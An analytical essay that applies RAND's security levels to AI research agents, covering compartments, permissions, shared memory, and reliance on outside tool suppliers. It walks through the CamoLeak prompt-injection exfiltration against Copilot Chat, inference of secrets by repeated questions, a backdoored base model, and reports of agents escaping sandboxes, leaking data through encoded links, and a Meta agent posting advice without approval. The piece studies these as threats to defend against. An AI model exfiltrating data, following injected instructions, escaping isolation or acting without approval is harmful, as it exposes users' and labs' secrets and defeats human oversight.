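The discussion below extends RAND's scenario by putting an AI agent in Dr. Chen's place and using the invented agent lab's recipe as the secret. This substitution and the conclusions about agents are not RAND's.

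Suppose the data team's agent asks the training team's agent how the recipe depends on the text. At level 2, the training team's agent has to judge how much to reveal, and current models are poor at this. Developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so the models don't learn to track who may know what. The paper cites a test in which models summarised meetings for several people and leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions. Training might improve this, but level 2 has no other barrier if the agent reveals too much. A lab with agents would therefore need level 3's software controls even against the weak attackers for whom RAND considers level 2 sufficient.

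Level 3's access lists work for agents as they do for people, if the lab has decided whose permissions an agent uses. The data team's agent has an account on SUMMIT's list, and the file server blocks it from ALPINE. Sharing a summary through a logged channel also works with agents, and the training team's agent could draft one in seconds for a person to approve.

The number of questions is a bigger problem. Dr. Chen asks one, but an agent may ask hundreds, and individually harmless answers can together reveal a secret, just as harmless messages in a trace can. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), several agents each have a table that reveals nothing sensitive by itself. Another agent questions them all and combines their answers to infer private facts that none of the tables contain.

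In the agent lab, the data team's agent might ask whether a batch of text should arrive before or after a certain point in training. If the answer depends on the secret switch point, seven yes-or-no answers can locate it to within one percentage point, because 2⁷ = 128. An alert for a first transfer would catch only the first answer. RAND also recommends alerts for unusual patterns, but seven questions in a morning may be normal for a busy agent. A better control is to limit the total number of answers about each secret across all copies of the agent, because seven copies could otherwise ask one question each.

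Nondisclosure agreements work because people understand them and fear the consequences of breaking them. They don't carry over to research agents, because nobody can sue an agent. The employees who run the agent can sign one, but that won't stop the agent from revealing something they never asked it to reveal.

Tracking derived files, which RAND introduces at level 4, could work better for agents than for people. Dr. Chen can memorize a paragraph and retype it on another computer, where the operating system has no way to connect it with the original. An agent has no memory outside the lab's systems, and apart from what is in the model's weights, all its information about a task comes through software that can keep a record. At this level, RAND also bans coding assistants that run on outside companies' servers, which helps keep that record complete.

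However, the software can't tell which sentence in an agent's report came from which file. The cautious rule is to tag everything the agent writes after it has read a tagged file. If an agent keeps its history, and each task has a probability q of involving such a file, the chance that its work carries the tag after t tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

With q = 5 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent after twenty tasks. Before long, the data team could hardly share anything. Starting each task with a fresh copy of the agent would keep the chance at 5 per cent. The same rule applies to training. If the lab trains a model on a tagged file, the weights derive from that file, and so does every answer the model gives.

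The hidden mark in Dr. Chen's copy is less useful, because an agent that rewords the summary may remove it. RAND's "canary traps" can survive rewording. The lab gives each recipient a slightly different version of the secret, such as a recipe with one altered setting, so it can tell whose version leaked. But an agent might use the altered setting in an experiment, so the lab would have to choose differences that don't affect the results.

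Many of level 5's restrictions on people are unnecessary for agents. A cooling-off period gives a person's knowledge time to become outdated, but a lab can shut down an agent in ALPINE and start a new one in SUMMIT. Travel limits and on-site housing protect employees from recruiters, blackmailers and thieves. The nearest equivalent for an agent is cutting off its internet access, which RAND already requires for the computers at this level.

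The rule on separate suppliers is much harder to satisfy. RAND wants the most sensitive compartments to use different vendors, so that compromising one supplier doesn't give an attacker access to them all. But agents in every compartment may run on the same base model, which would make it a common supplier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to put security flaws into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If an attacker planted similar behaviour in the lab's base model, it would be present in every compartment. The lab could use different models in different compartments, but some teams would have to work with a weaker one.

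### Wiping a copy and keeping its memory

A lab can erase what an agent learned during a task, which it can't do with a human researcher. It can confine a copy of the agent to one compartment and delete the copy's prompt, notes and working files when the task ends. It could even let a temporary copy read two compartments and answer one question, then erase the copy. Only the answer would remain, and someone could check it before releasing it, whereas a person who had read both compartments would remember them for years.

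Erasing the copy achieves little if the agent has already written what it learned into a shared memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group. While helping one scientist with crystallography experiments, it saves successful methods to a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished research. The agent saves whatever helps it do its job and has no mechanism for separating confidential information from the rest.

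Shared logs can also carry secrets between compartments. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents learn from one another's failures, they also receive any sensitive information in the failed attempts. A bank of failures like the one that helped Wang's agents would show every team's agents what went wrong in experiments 37 and 38. If the lab then trained its next base model on logs from all the compartments, even a copy with an empty memory could contain secrets from each of them.

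Giving all agents one memory and relying on the system to work out who may see what doesn't work well yet. *GateMem* (2026) tested this in 91 long invented episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and homes, with an average of about 13 people in each. It scores a system by

G = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

where U is the share of permitted questions it answers properly, A is the share of tests in which it fails to protect restricted information, and F is the share in which it fails to forget something a user asked it to delete. Because the terms are multiplied, a useful system that leaks half of what it should protect loses half its score. No system did well on all three. Putting the full history into the prompt often gave the best score but used many tokens. Systems that searched a memory were often cheaper, but they still revealed restricted or deleted information. A system could also pass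 the deletion test without erasing anything from disk, as long as it stopped revealing the information. A lab that needs to destroy a secret has to check the storage as well.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a design closer to RAND's compartments. Each agent's memory is private unless someone explicitly shares it, and the software never automatically shares entries labelled highly sensitive. It also records where each entry came from and keeps a separate access log for each agent. This would keep ALPINE's notes out of SUMMIT if the labels were right. But agents write thousands of notes, and a note such as "halve the step after the switch" might not look sensitive to the person or software labelling it.

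### The agent in the middle

Large projects often use a coordinating agent that divides up the work and collects the results. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studied how secrets spread in such systems when nobody is attacking them. The study ran 485 scenarios, each starting with two agents that were allowed to know a protected value. It then added agents under a coordinator, in a hierarchy, or as equals that talked to one another directly.

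The overall rate of disclosure stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent, but disclosure to the added agents reached 52.2 per cent. Counting leaks without recording who received them would have shown almost no change. These rates may not apply to an AI lab, since the choice of software to connect the agents was enough to change leakage by a factor of 150.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that looks for protected values in each message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises them if not. It let through 94.1 per cent of the permitted disclosures, while a filter that removed every protected value it found let through 20.5 per cent. The two filters stopped forbidden disclosures about equally well. With the new filter, 29.25 per cent of forbidden disclosures still got through, compared with 96.7 per cent without a filter.

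In 95.5 per cent of the remaining cases, the filter had not recognised the value at all. A research idea is usually harder to recognise than a name or an account number, so a filter like this might miss even more in an AI lab. It would help reduce accidental leaks between teams, but a lab could not rely on it to protect its best training recipe.

A coordinator that reads everything also undoes the main benefit of RAND's top level, which is that an attacker has to break into each compartment separately. Someone who obtained the coordinator's prompt would get results from all of them. The coordinator can also leak secrets in normal use. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) describes an AI system that searches documents at several levels of classification. The system breaches security by giving an analyst a summary based on a document she isn't cleared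 to see.

In RAND's level 5 scenario, administrators know that Dr. Chen has made a request and where to send it, but they can't read the technical content. A coordinator would be safer if it were limited in the same way and saw only the name of each task, its compartment and whether it is finished. Ordinary software could do this without a language model. But this coordinator could not notice that a result in ALPINE solves a problem in SUMMIT, and noticing such connections may be the main reason to have an intelligent coordinator.

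### What compartments cost automated research

RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about measures that would reduce productivity, make collaboration harder or change a company's culture. Those who wanted strict security and those who worried about the expense generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they differed on whether the secrets were worth it. Some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most experts with an intelligence background considered them essential for protection against states.

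When agents do the research, travel limits and housing rules affect fewer people. But separating results could hold back research more, because agents can try combinations far faster than people can. The agent lab's recipe is an example of a discovery that compartments could have prevented. Experiments 37 and 38 each made only one of the recipe's two changes, and both failed. If the two records had been in separate compartments, each team would have seen only one failed change, and perhaps nobody would have tried the two together.

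Compartments could keep a lab from combining many of its techniques. A hundred techniques form 4,950 pairs. If the lab divides the techniques equally among ten compartments, each compartment contains 45 pairs, or 450 in all. The other 4,500 pairs, about 91 per cent, are split between compartments. Most of these are probably worthless, and a sensible lab would put techniques that are likely to interact in the same compartment, but it can do that only for interactions it already expects.

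Waiting for approvals disrupts agents less than people when the tasks are separate. A person who waits two days may lose track of the work, while a lab can save an agent's state, use the chips for something else and resume exactly where it stopped. But the delays add up when each experiment depends on the last. Twenty one-hour experiments in a row take 20 hours, or 100 hours if each also needs a four-hour approval from another compartment.

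Agents can also work from summaries, as Dr. Chen does. Summaries suited her question because she needed to know how the recipe behaved, not how it worked. Finding a new combination often requires knowing how the recipe works too, so the more useful a summary is for invention, the less it protects. If SUMMIT's agents learned that switching the text makes the gradients larger, they might think of halving the adjustments, but a summary that included this fact would already reveal half the recipe.

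The lab could instead let agents test a combination without reading its parts. RAND's level 3 includes a system that assembles secret components only while a particular job is running, then removes them or restricts access to them. An agent could use it to run ALPINE's method on SUMMIT's text and receive only the final score. At the agent lab's price of $2,000 an experiment, testing all 4,500 pairs that cross a boundary would cost $9 million. Agents that could read both sets of notes might pick out the few dozen pairs worth trying.

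A lab could measure this loss before committing to a level. It would have two groups of agents repeat a search whose result it already knows, one group with access to everything and the other divided into compartments. Both groups would need a base model that had never been trained on the answer. The lab could then weigh the difference in time and computing against the value of the secret.

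## Whose permissions a research agent uses

An access list names people, so a lab has to decide whose rights the file server should check when an agent requests a file. The agent can use the rights of the employee who gave it the task, have its own account, or receive temporary rights for that task alone. OpenAI chose the first option for an agent that its staff use to search company data.

### OpenAI's data agent

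*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions from employees, including research teams, about the data in 70,000 internal datasets. An employee asks a question in plain English, and the agent finds the right tables, writes and runs a database query, and tries again if the result looks wrong. VentureBeat reports that more than 4,000 of OpenAI's roughly 5,000 employees use the data team's tools, and that the team thinks the agent saves two to four hours per query.

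The agent's access is "strictly pass-through", meaning it can query only the tables its user could already query. If the user lacks permission, the agent reports this or uses another dataset the user is allowed to open. It can also search Slack messages and documents. The company stores these with their permissions, and a retrieval service checks those permissions whenever someone asks a question.

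Shared memory is harder to control. When a user corrects the agent, it offers to save the lesson, either for that user or in a "global" memory for everyone. One lesson recorded the exact text needed to pick out a particular experiment in the data. Xu and colleagues explain how permissions apply to tables and documents, but not how they apply to global memory. Without a permission check, a lesson saved by someone on a secret project could reveal to the whole company what the project is testing. A simple precaution would be to give each lesson the access list of the most restricted table used in the conversation that produced it.

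### One request with three sets of rights

Suppose a researcher on the invented lab's data team asks an agent to compare the last twenty trial runs on new mathematics text. Twelve of the logs are in her team's folder. The other eight are in the training team's compartment and contain the secret recipe. She can open 3,000 files, and the agent's own account, which serves both teams, can open 20,000.

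| Rights the agent uses | Files it could open | Trial logs it reads |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's | 3,000 | 12 |
| Its own | 20,000 | 20 |
| A grant for this task | 12 | 12 |

If the agent uses the researcher's own permissions, it compares only the twelve runs she may open, and the recipe stays secret. The server should hide the other eight logs completely, because she could infer from an access-denied message that the training team is testing her text. It should also record that an agent opened the files on her behalf, so that an investigator can distinguish what she read from what the agent read.

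With its own rights, the agent compares all twenty runs and tells her that the new text helps most after 60 per cent of the run. Every access was authorised, because the server checked the agent's name and never hers. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy: it has wide access and uses it for someone with narrow access. Telling the agent to consider who is asking would leave the decision to a model's judgement. The server can instead require both the agent and the researcher to be on the list. If A is the set of files the agent may open and U the set the researcher may open, the agent gets only

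A ∩ U

If the agent gives part of the work to a second agent, it also has to pass on the researcher's identity. Otherwise the second agent's server receives a request from a trusted program, and the same failure happens one step later.

Giving an agent its own account still has advantages. The agent can work overnight when no employee is logged in, and an administrator can shut it down by disabling one account. If the agent's job is narrow, such as checking that programs compile, its account can have far fewer permissions than any employee's.

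A grant for one task adds a third set, T, the files that the task requires:

A ∩ U ∩ T

Ordinary software issues the agent a digital pass to read the twelve logs for an hour, and the file server refuses everything else. Someone who tricks the agent can then reach twelve files instead of 3,000. T is hard to choose in advance for some tasks. The files needed to compare known runs are easy to list, but an agent investigating why a run failed may not know which file it needs until it has read the previous one. If it asks for thirty more files in a day and a person takes ten minutes to approve each, it waits five hours. If software approves every request automatically, the agent has borrowed rights again. A lab could automate approval for ordinary files and require a person to approve requests for files in a compartment.

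The pass expires after an hour, but the agent's notes on what it read remain, so the lab has to delete or restrict them separately.

### The incident at Meta

An agent can also expose files it never opens. In March 2026, The Information reported that an engineer at Meta had used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, and unauthorised staff could then access systems containing sensitive company and user data.

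The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* says the exposure lasted nearly two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident but said that no one had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

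Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." The employee who followed the advice evidently had permission to make the change, so stricter limits on what the agent could read would not have prevented it.

A pass that allowed reading but not posting would have forced the engineer to look at the answer first. The engineer might have noticed the mistake or posted it anyway. Checking the change itself would be safer. Software can count how many people can open a system before and after a change, and hold any large increase until a second person approves it. That works whether the bad advice comes from an agent or a colleague.

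### Permitted files that add up to a secret

Even correct permissions can fail to protect a secret, because a server checks files one at a time. In the invented lab, the data researcher can't open the recipe, but she can open three records that all staff use, and together they reveal it. The computing schedule shows that a successful run lasted fifty days. Storage statistics show that the run switched from web pages to mathematics and code after thirty days. A chart for spotting faulty machines shows that the adjustments to the weights halved at the same moment.

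An agent might find the answer in the three records by accident, whereas a person would have to suspect it was there and spend an afternoon looking. When OpenAI's agent can't open a dataset, it looks for alternatives. That helps with most questions, but here an agent that did the same could rebuild a restricted file from unrestricted ones. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would not prevent this, and neither would permissions granted only for the task, if they covered all three records.

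The lab could forbid any one task from opening all three records. Without the machine chart, the researcher would learn when to change the text but not that she must also halve the adjustments, and a run with only one of these changes fails. But someone first has to notice that the combination is dangerous. The lab could give that job to an agent that knows the recipe and searches the open records for ways to reconstruct it. The agent's trace would show how to steal the recipe, so the trace would belong in the training team's compartment.

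### Prompt injection and CamoLeak

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment. A model receives its user's request and this material as one stream of text and cannot reliably identify which parts it should follow. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, because the agent can carry out the hidden instructions using its own.

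Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes such an attack on Copilot Chat, an assistant on GitHub. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the company, put instructions in a part of a proposed code change that GitHub does not display. When another user asked Copilot to explain the change, it followed the hidden instructions. Copilot had the same permissions as that user, so it could open the user's private code. It then sent out what it found as a series of encoded image requests, which the user's browser made automatically.

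SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* also reports that Mayraz used the method to obtain secret keys and the description of an unpatched security flaw from private projects. GitHub fixed the problem by August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

GitHub had dealt with a similar flaw the year before. Willison writes in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that a chat assistant is at risk whenever it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can display images from the web. GitHub first responded by blocking images from websites it did not trust. CamoLeak got around that kind of defence by sending its requests through GitHub's own image service. A list of approved destinations is therefore safe only if none of them will forward data elsewhere.

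In this attack, Copilot used the victim's permissions, as it was designed to. The victim was allowed to read the stolen code, so Copilot was too. Limiting Copilot's permissions to the task would have reduced the loss, because explaining a change to one project doesn't require access to every private project the user can open.

Research agents are especially exposed to hidden instructions because their work includes reading outside papers and code. A lab could have one agent with no access to secrets read the outside material and send a summary to another agent that has access. But the summary may repeat the hidden instructions, so the second agent still needs some protection against them.

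### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking gives each piece of data a label and carries the label over to anything made from it. For secrecy, the label is the set of people who may see the data. If an agent combines x and y to make z, the readers of z are

L(z) = L(x) ∩ L(y)

and software lets the agent send z only if every recipient is in L(z). The Microsoft researchers' rule for training a model on restricted files has the same form, but here the software applies it to every message.

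In the example request, only the two people who belong to both teams may see a comparison that uses both sets of logs. The software would not send it to the researcher even if the agent had wide access and judged the answer harmless. Filters that search messages for protected values tend to miss the recipe in the text, but this software would not need to detect it.

Another kind of label records whether the data came from a trusted source. Software can then prevent text on an outside web page from determining which files the agent opens or where it sends the results, a protection Copilot lacked.

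Labels become useless if they spread to everything, as RAND's file tags would with an agent that keeps its history. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this. In their system, CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside material. A second model reads that material but can't open files or send messages. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks the origin of each value separately, so a date taken from a public page doesn't inherit the restrictions of a secret log.

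CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office-style tasks such as managing email, using a bank's website and booking travel, with attacks hidden in the material. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on a model spotting the attack.

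Preventing outside material from influencing an agent's plan would probably limit the agent more in research. A program for paying a bill can be written before anyone opens the bill, but the agent in the invented lab chose experiment 38 because of what went wrong in experiment 37. Under this restriction, an agent also couldn't read a new paper and decide to try its method. The lab would have to let some untrusted text affect the work, perhaps only when choosing experiments that have no access to secrets.

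Tracking doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. The summary that RAND's Dr. Chen needs comes from a secret recipe, so no one may send it to her under its current label. Before it can be sent, someone who knows the recipe has to judge it safe and change the label. Tracking also won't flag the combination of the three open records unless the lab has added a rule about it, because all staff may read each record and therefore all three together.

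### Agents that have to keep a confidence

Labels matter more because agents often can't judge for themselves what to reveal, as tests in company settings suggest. *CRMArena-Pro*, which Huang and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2025, tested agents in a simulated system for managing sales and customers. Some requests were for private customer details or confidential company knowledge, and the agents almost never refused them. Instructions about confidentiality helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks.

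Protecting a secret is harder still when an agent needs it to do its job. *MAGPIE*, also from 2025, contains 200 tasks in which several agents have to reach an agreement, and each has private information that affects what it should accept. GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1 per cent of this information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 per cent, even when explicitly instructed to keep it private. A research agent negotiating with another team for computing time would face a similar problem, since the best argument for its experiment may be the secret result that prompted it.

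Both tests used models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better, although no system did well on every part of *GateMem*. A lab can reasonably use an agent's discretion as an extra safeguard behind access checks, but the tests give little reason to rely on discretion alone.

### Training without the live internet

An agent that has read a secret needs a route out of the lab to send it to a competitor. In 2026 OpenAI closed the most obvious route, internet access, for its models in training, mainly because it was worried about what the models might do online. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company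 had already strengthened its security after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but that the improvements had proved insufficient.

Later in October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

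When a lab's models search a copy of the web stored inside the company, a model that follows a hidden instruction has no live website to send secrets to. The models' ordinary searches also stay inside the company, so search companies can't see what the lab is working on. If the lab copies large parts of the web in bulk, website owners can't see which pages its models use.

Even a very slow connection can leak a short secret. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and had reportedly created nearly a million links containing encoded information. At one byte per link, a thousand links could carry a one-kilobyte training recipe. OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which may be fast enough to interrupt an agent attacking another system. But a connection running at a million bits a second would send the recipe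 in less than a hundredth of a second.

The isolation may have gaps. OpenAI had its strongest models attack it, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of findings: escapes from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The last of these could carry a secret from one compartment to another without using the internet. A stored web page can also contain hidden instructions that an attacker planted before the lab copied it. The rule covers training and evaluation, but the data agent that OpenAI described in January could search the web for its users.

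Security work had already slowed OpenAI's research before the September pause. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that stricter protection of its research environments had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has not published a separate figure for the cost of going offline.

Some of the drawbacks of working from a copy of the web depend on how often the lab updates it. If it does so every thirty days, a new paper or software fix takes fifteen days on average to reach the model. Daily updates would cut the average to half a day, but each would give an attacker another chance to plant instructions. The copy also can't replace outside services that have to compute a new answer, such as the AI reviewing tools that some research agents use. A lab whose agents run on another company's model can't cut the outside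 connection at all, because every prompt has to leave the lab.

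## Research done with a rival's or a supplier's AI tools

An AI lab that uses another company's model, coding tool or logging service shows that tool provider part of its research. A lab can choose a provider carefully and still find a year later that a competitor owns it, as could have happened to any lab using the coding tool Cursor.

Cursor is a program for writing code. It passes requests to AI models, some made by Cursor and others by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers picked it partly because it felt neutral between those companies (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later that year or to pay $10 billion for working together, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026). SpaceX had completed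 the purchase by late August. It then renamed the product Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

### The data that came with Cursor

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that xAI, which makes a rival to Claude, relied on Cursor to write code. Outsiders learned this in January 2026, when Anthropic cut xAI's staff off from Claude. Until then, xAI had been sending its programmers' requests through Cursor to Anthropic.

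Cursor also trained its own coding model, Composer, on its users' data. PitchBook (2026) lists the model and the continuing supply of data among the things SpaceX was paying for, and Semafor expected the data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Composer may not have learned any lab's secrets, because a company's contract can keep its code out of training.

A customer's protection depended on the type of account. In June, the marketing analyst Christopher Penn compared Cursor's and xAI's published terms for customers without a business contract and found Cursor's privacy protections significantly stronger. In *Warning* (2026), he urged those customers who had used private data with Cursor to switch to another product and request deletion before the sale closed. Penn is not a lawyer, and a company may not do what its terms promise. His advice was still sensible, because requesting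 deletion takes little effort and a new owner can change the terms.

According to daily.dev, business customers worried instead about their data contracts and about the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic kept none of the data that Cursor sent them. Analysts recommended a change-of-control clause, which lets a customer cancel if its supplier gets a new owner. A good clause would also require the supplier to delete the customer's data before the new owner can use it.

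The timing of such a clause matters because Cursor and SpaceX began working together on model training in April, months before the sale closed. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) reports that xAI's top lawyer told its staff in May to limit contact with Cursor's employees to what the partnership required. That rule covers conversations, but software can also move data between two companies.

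Cursor's engineers came across a possible example while developing Grok Bot, an AI agent that SpaceX introduced in August. Staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation does not prove that any did. The concern arose before the sale was complete, so a contract clause that took effect at closing would not yet have applied. A lab would need a clause that takes effect as soon as its supplier agrees to develop models with a competitor.

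A tool can also leak its owner's data. In November a flaw in Grok Build exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, including SpaceX's own AI unit (Dent, 2026, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*). Grok Build was then a separate SpaceX tool, and Cursor took the name on 30 November. According to Faisal (2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*), the older tool now runs on Cursor's software for controlling agents.

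### When competitors supply each other

OpenAI had a contract to supply models to Cursor, but it did not trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and analysts were recommending the same protection to Cursor's customers.

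On 2 December OpenAI reversed its decision and agreed to keep its models in Grok Build (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*). A lab using the tool would have had 76 days' notice to replace OpenAI's models, and would then have learned that it could keep them. Such decisions depend on negotiations between two competitors, and their customers take no part.

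Anthropic took the opposite approach in August. Hours after Musk dismissed OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI. But in June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic had cut Windsurf off with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

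Later that summer Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. The State of AI attributes this to benchmarking, running a model through tests to compare it with others. Anthropic's commercial terms at the time barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal in the industry and useful for safety.

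Both companies had a reasonable case. A developer can't tell whether its model is safer than a rival's without testing the rival's. But the same test results show the developer where its next model has to improve. Benchmarking a rival's model also exposes information about the tester. Anyone at Anthropic who could read OpenAI's prompts would have learned which abilities OpenAI was measuring and when.

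AI developers have also been buying suppliers of data and research software, in whole or in part. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose contractors write and grade training examples for AI developers. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, but said it had started to do so before the deal. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, which made software for recording and comparing training runs, and Neptune announced that it would close its service to other customers. A company like Neptune holds records of its customers' failed experiments, which are valuable to a competitor.

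### One prompt and the companies that handle it

Suppose a researcher at the invented agent lab asks a coding tool, "Why does the error jump when we switch to mathematics at 60 per cent?" The tool sends out the question with several thousand lines that may help a model answer it, such as the training program and the log of yesterday's run. Those lines include the instruction to halve the weight adjustments.

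The request goes first to the company that makes the tool. That company may forward it to a reseller of access to many models. The reseller forwards it to the model's developer, which may keep its computers in another company's data centre. Each company can hold different material on different terms.

| Company | What it may hold | How long | Who could read it | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
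| Tool company | The request, attached files, an index of the lab's code, the answer | Until its terms or the customer require deletion | Engineers fixing faults, and a later owner | Depends on the account; Cursor trained Composer on user data |
| Reseller | The request and the answer | Set by its own terms, which the lab may never have seen | Its staff and the companies it forwards prompts to | Depends on every company it uses |
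| Model developer | The request and the answer | Often a fixed period for abuse checks, or not at all under a special contract | Staff who investigate abuse | Business contracts usually forbid it |
| Data-centre owner | Text in the computers' memory while the model runs | Seconds, unless the developer also stores logs there | Someone who gains control of the machines | None, unless it copies the text |

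The owner of a data centre can also be a competitor. The Pragmatic Engineer noted that Anthropic was renting a good part of SpaceX's computing capacity in May 2026. A lab that used Claude instead of Grok to keep its prompts away from SpaceX could still have had them processed on SpaceX's machines. Owning a data centre does not by itself let a company read what its tenants' computers are doing, but physical access makes some attacks easier.

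A lab often negotiates with only one of these companies. If company i keeps a prompt for Rᵢ days, some copy of the prompt lasts for

R = max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

A lab might persuade the model's developer to keep nothing, but if the tool company keeps prompts for 30 days and the reseller keeps them for a year, each prompt is still stored for a year. Similarly, a prompt can end up in a model's weights if any one of these companies has permission to train on it.

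A court can also extend a retention period. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted prompts sent through its programming interface for businesses after 30 days. That May, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered the company to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not cover customers whose contracts required OpenAI to keep no prompts, because OpenAI had no prompts of theirs to preserve.

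Bloomberg's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), an opinion article by a lawyer and a patent agent at Venable, argues that secrets leak faster and more often through the logs and memories that AI tools keep of everyday work than through model training. Many companies ask only whether a provider trains on their data. The article advises them to cover logs and memories in their contracts too, and to keep confidential material out of any agent that stores prompts unless they control the system and can enforce deletion.

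If a supplier has already trained on the material, the customer has few remedies. Retraining the model without it is expensive. Bloomberg cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, a 2023 model. Regulators have sometimes intervened, as when the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had trained on improperly obtained biometric data. But that case concerned consumers' faces, and a lab would first have to prove that its recipe was in a rival's model.

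### Two million marked prompts

Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested what companies do with prompts in practice, as opposed to what contracts require. They sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and login credentials as bait. If anyone opened an address or used the credentials, Dragos could tell which prompt they came from.

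Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to BagheeraAltered's newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026). Dragos reported evidence of three kinds of failure: attackers had broken into providers, companies in inference marketplaces had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation, and services had mishandled private data. An inference marketplace is a reseller that passes each prompt to one of many companies running models, often choosing by price, and the customer may not know which company received it.

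Logging in to an AWS account with someone else's credentials is stronger evidence of intent than visiting a web address, although criminals automate such logins too. Security software often opens web addresses automatically to check them for viruses, so a visit may mean only that a machine scanned the prompt. In either case, at least part of the prompt had reached a party that should not have had it.

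The test can't detect a thief who never tries the planted password. A competitor who found a training recipe in the same prompt would use the recipe and have no reason to try the password. The test therefore shows that some prompts leaked, but it can't set an upper limit on how many. It is also better at detecting petty criminals than the patient, well-funded attackers a leading lab has most reason to fear.

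Nor does a total for all services show whether the largest providers are safe. Even a perfect result for one of them would be weaker than it looks. If a provider received n marked prompts and nobody touched the bait in any of them, the highest rate of misuse r still consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

With 100,000 marked prompts, r is 3 in 100,000, so a lab whose agents sent ten million prompts could still have 300 misused. The calculation also assumes that prompts leak one at a time, but an intruder who breaks into a provider's log store gets them all at once, perhaps the day after the test ends. A clean result would therefore be good evidence against routine snooping but not against a future break-in.

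Labs could run a smaller version themselves. A lab that uses three tools could put a different set of fake credentials in the prompts it sends through each one, mixed in with its ordinary work. If anyone used the credentials, the lab would know which route had leaked, and possibly which company to stop using.

### Why providers keep prompts and turn away rivals

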